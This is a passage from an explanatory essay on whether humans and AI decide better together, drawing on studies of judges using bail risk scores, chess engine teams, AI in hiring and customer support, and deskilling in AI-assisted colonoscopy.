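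One solution uses the differences in leniency between judges, in the many courts that assign cases by rota. Suppose that a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, 18 of whom commit offences, while a strict judge releases 80 of 100 similar defendants, 14 of whom do. Researchers can then have the algorithm choose ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. If eight of those ten went on to offend, jailing them would have left 80 people free and only 10 offenders among them, four fewer than the strict judge released. The researchers know all these outcomes because everyone counted was in fact released. However, the calculation tests the algorithm together with the lenient judge, who had already chosen ten people to jail.

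In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used this method, among others, on cases from New York City. They estimated that an algorithm could cut crime by released defendants by up to 24.7% without jailing more people.

Researchers can also extend the trend across judges. If 15% of released defendants offend under judges who release 70% of people, 17% under those who release 80% and 19% under those who release 90%, then about 21% of defendants would probably offend if judges released everybody. This estimate is reliable only if the trend continues.

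### Judges who overrule a risk score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed new methods of this kind to study judges who could overrule an algorithm. When judges did so, 90% of them made less accurate decisions than the algorithm would have. Most of their overrides were no better than ignoring recommendations at random.

The other 10% of judges outperformed the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Angelova and colleagues offer suggestive evidence that these judges did better because they were more likely to use relevant private information and less likely to overreact to striking events. For example, a judge might become harsher with all defendants for a while after someone she released commits a shocking crime, even though that crime has no bearing on their cases.

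These judges seem to have recognised real broken legs, while most of their colleagues saw exceptions where there were none. This supports the idea that people can know things an algorithm doesn't take into account, but here that knowledge rarely improved decisions. A court could let only the best judges overrule the algorithm, but it would have to keep checking their results on new cases, because some judges will rank near the top by luck.

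Judges may also follow or overrule an algorithm for reasons unrelated to what they notice about a case. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), judges facing re-election became much more likely just before the vote to follow advice to jail high-risk defendants. They returned to their earlier behaviour soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) compares cases in which judges received recommendations with cases in which they did not. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a decision, perhaps because a judge who followed official advice is easier to defend if something goes wrong.

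### An experiment that favoured the judge

Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2024). Their randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, covered almost 1,900 cases. A judge decided whether to release each defendant on a signed promise to return or require cash bail. In a random half of the cases, the judge also saw a risk score and a recommendation based on it.

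Random assignment partly solves the selective labels problem. The two halves should contain equal numbers of people who would behave well without cash bail. If the judge releases 60 such people in one half and 55 in the other, she must have demanded bail from five more of them in the second half, although nobody can identify those five. The comparison with the algorithm alone gives only a range, because the outcome is unknown when the algorithm would have released someone but the judge demanded bail.

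The recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. The algorithm alone generally did worse than the judge, whether or not she had its advice, and it recommended unnecessary cash bail more often for non-white defendants than for white ones. In a later version of the paper, a language model in the judge's place also did worse than the judge.

The conflict with Angelova and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because the two studies count errors differently. Ben-Michael and colleagues judged the algorithm by its own recommendations and counted unnecessary bail as an error. Angelova and colleagues compared judges with an algorithm that released the same share of people. An invented example with 100 defendants, 20 of whom would misbehave if released without bail, shows how much this matters:

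| | Bail demanded | Unnecessary bail | Misbehaviour missed | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 20 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Algorithm with its own cut-off | 40 | 26 | 6 | 32 |
| Algorithm limited to 20 people | 20 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The algorithm ranks people by risk better than the judge does, but its cut-off is too harsh. It therefore does worse than the judge with its own cut-off and better when it is limited to demanding bail as often as she does. The result also depends on how much weight each kind of error gets. If missing one case of misbehaviour is as bad as five unnecessary demands for bail, the algorithm does better even with its own cut-off, scoring 56 to the judge's 72 (lower is better). Choosing that weight is a value judgement that court records cannot settle.

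The studies also examined different decisions. A defendant who can pay cash bail goes free, so requiring it is not the same as jailing him. And an experiment on one judge can't show how judges vary. The Dane County judge may have been as good as the best tenth of judges in the other study.

### Chess teams

For years, the most popular example of synergy came from chess. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both men could consult a chess program, or *engine*. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3. In his essay *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov wrote that the engine had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. Using the same software can narrow the gap in people's performance, as it did when physicians' scores became more alike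 with AI.

In 2005, the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, which allowed any mixture of people and computers. Several grandmasters entered with computers, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won using three computers at once. Kasparov credited their skill at getting the computers to analyze particular positions deeply. He concluded that a weak player with a computer and a good process could beat a strong computer, and even a strong player with a computer and a worse process.

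This result supports the fourth claim in the chain, about having a process that turns differences into better decisions. It is weaker evidence about human perspectives, because the winners also had three computers. To measure what the people added, the tournament would have needed another entry with the same three computers and a fixed rule for choosing between their moves.

Engines alone later caught up with the teams, most accounts say in the 2010s. The date is hard to establish because teams and engines rarely used equal hardware, and very strong opponents draw most of their games, which leaves few wins and losses to compare. Correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move, still allows engines, and most games at its highest level now end in draws. If the engine's move is good enough to draw, a person has few mistakes to correct.

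People have also become less necessary in building engines. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, knowing only the rules. It then played Stockfish, a leading engine whose method of judging positions people had written and tuned. In a 1,000-game match reported in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

In chess, as in medicine and law, people must make hard judgements under time pressure and decide when to trust a machine. But both chess players can see every piece, so a human partner has no information that the engine lacks. The rules never change, nobody disputes what counts as winning, and an engine can learn from its mistakes over millions of games. A judge, by contrast, may hear something in court that is missing from the file, and may never find out whether her decision was right.

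Chess is therefore a good guide to tasks in which the person and the machine have the same evidence, and reading a single mammogram comes close to that. We can learn little from it about a consultation in which the patient mentions a lump that nobody has written down, and we can't use it to settle who should decide how many needless recalls are acceptable for each cancer found early.

### Language models in hiring and customer service

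Field experiments with language models have begun to measure results that matter to employers, but they usually lack a group in which the AI makes the decision. *Voice AI in Firms* (Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel, 2025) came close to including one. About 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines had an interview with a human recruiter, an AI voice agent, or whichever they preferred, but human recruiters made every hiring decision.

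Applicants interviewed by the AI received 12% more job offers and were 18% more likely to start work. They were also 17% more likely to still be in the job after a month, so the recruiters were not simply accepting weaker candidates. The AI did the interviews and people made the hiring decisions, although one might expect people to be better at drawing out information and software to be better at weighing it. The experiment doesn't show whether people should have kept the decision, because nobody hired a random group of applicants on the AI's recommendation alone.

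In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer support workers as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced workers gained most and the best workers gained little, probably because the system had learned from the best workers' conversations. The result shows augmentation, since workers did better with the AI than without it. Testing for synergy would have required sending some customers to the AI alone.

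### What happens to people's skill

These comparisons all treat a person's ability as fixed, but using AI may change it. In colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark possible growths on the screen during the examination. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined what happened when doctors at four Polish centres started using such a system and then worked without it.

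The study covered 19 experienced doctors, from three months before the AI arrived to three months after. Once the centres had the AI, doctors used it on some days and not on others:

| | Examinations | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who got used to the AI's marks became less attentive when working without them.

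This is plausible, but the design allows other explanations. The researchers compared two periods without randomly assigning doctors to use AI, and they had no comparison group of doctors who never used it. The patients may have differed between the periods. The doctors also did more examinations after the AI arrived (1,382, up from 795), so they may have been more tired or rushed. Even when they used the AI, they found adenomas less often than they had before it arrived. Because AI usually increases detection in randomised trials, this suggests either that something else had changed or that the loss of skill was large enough to outweigh the AI's help. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, although they could change a habit in that time.

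In the customer support study, by contrast, workers who had been using the AI assistant still performed better when it broke down than they had before it arrived. They seem to have learned from its suggestions. A suggested reply shows a new worker how an expert would handle a complaint, whereas a box around a growth may only save an experienced doctor from searching for it. AI may therefore help some people learn and make others less careful, depending on what they already know and what the software shows them.

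For a human-AI team, the kind of skill that fades matters more than the amount. Suppose the AI marks 80 of 100 adenomas and a doctor would find half of the other 20, so together they find 90. If she becomes careless only about the obvious adenomas that the AI always marks, the team still finds 90, although she will do badly whenever the system is switched off. If she stops searching and waits for the marks, the team finds only 80. Budzyń and colleagues' figures are consistent with both possibilities. To tell them apart, researchers could show doctors recorded examinations without any marks, before and after a year of using AI, and count how many of the adenomas missed by the AI they find each time.
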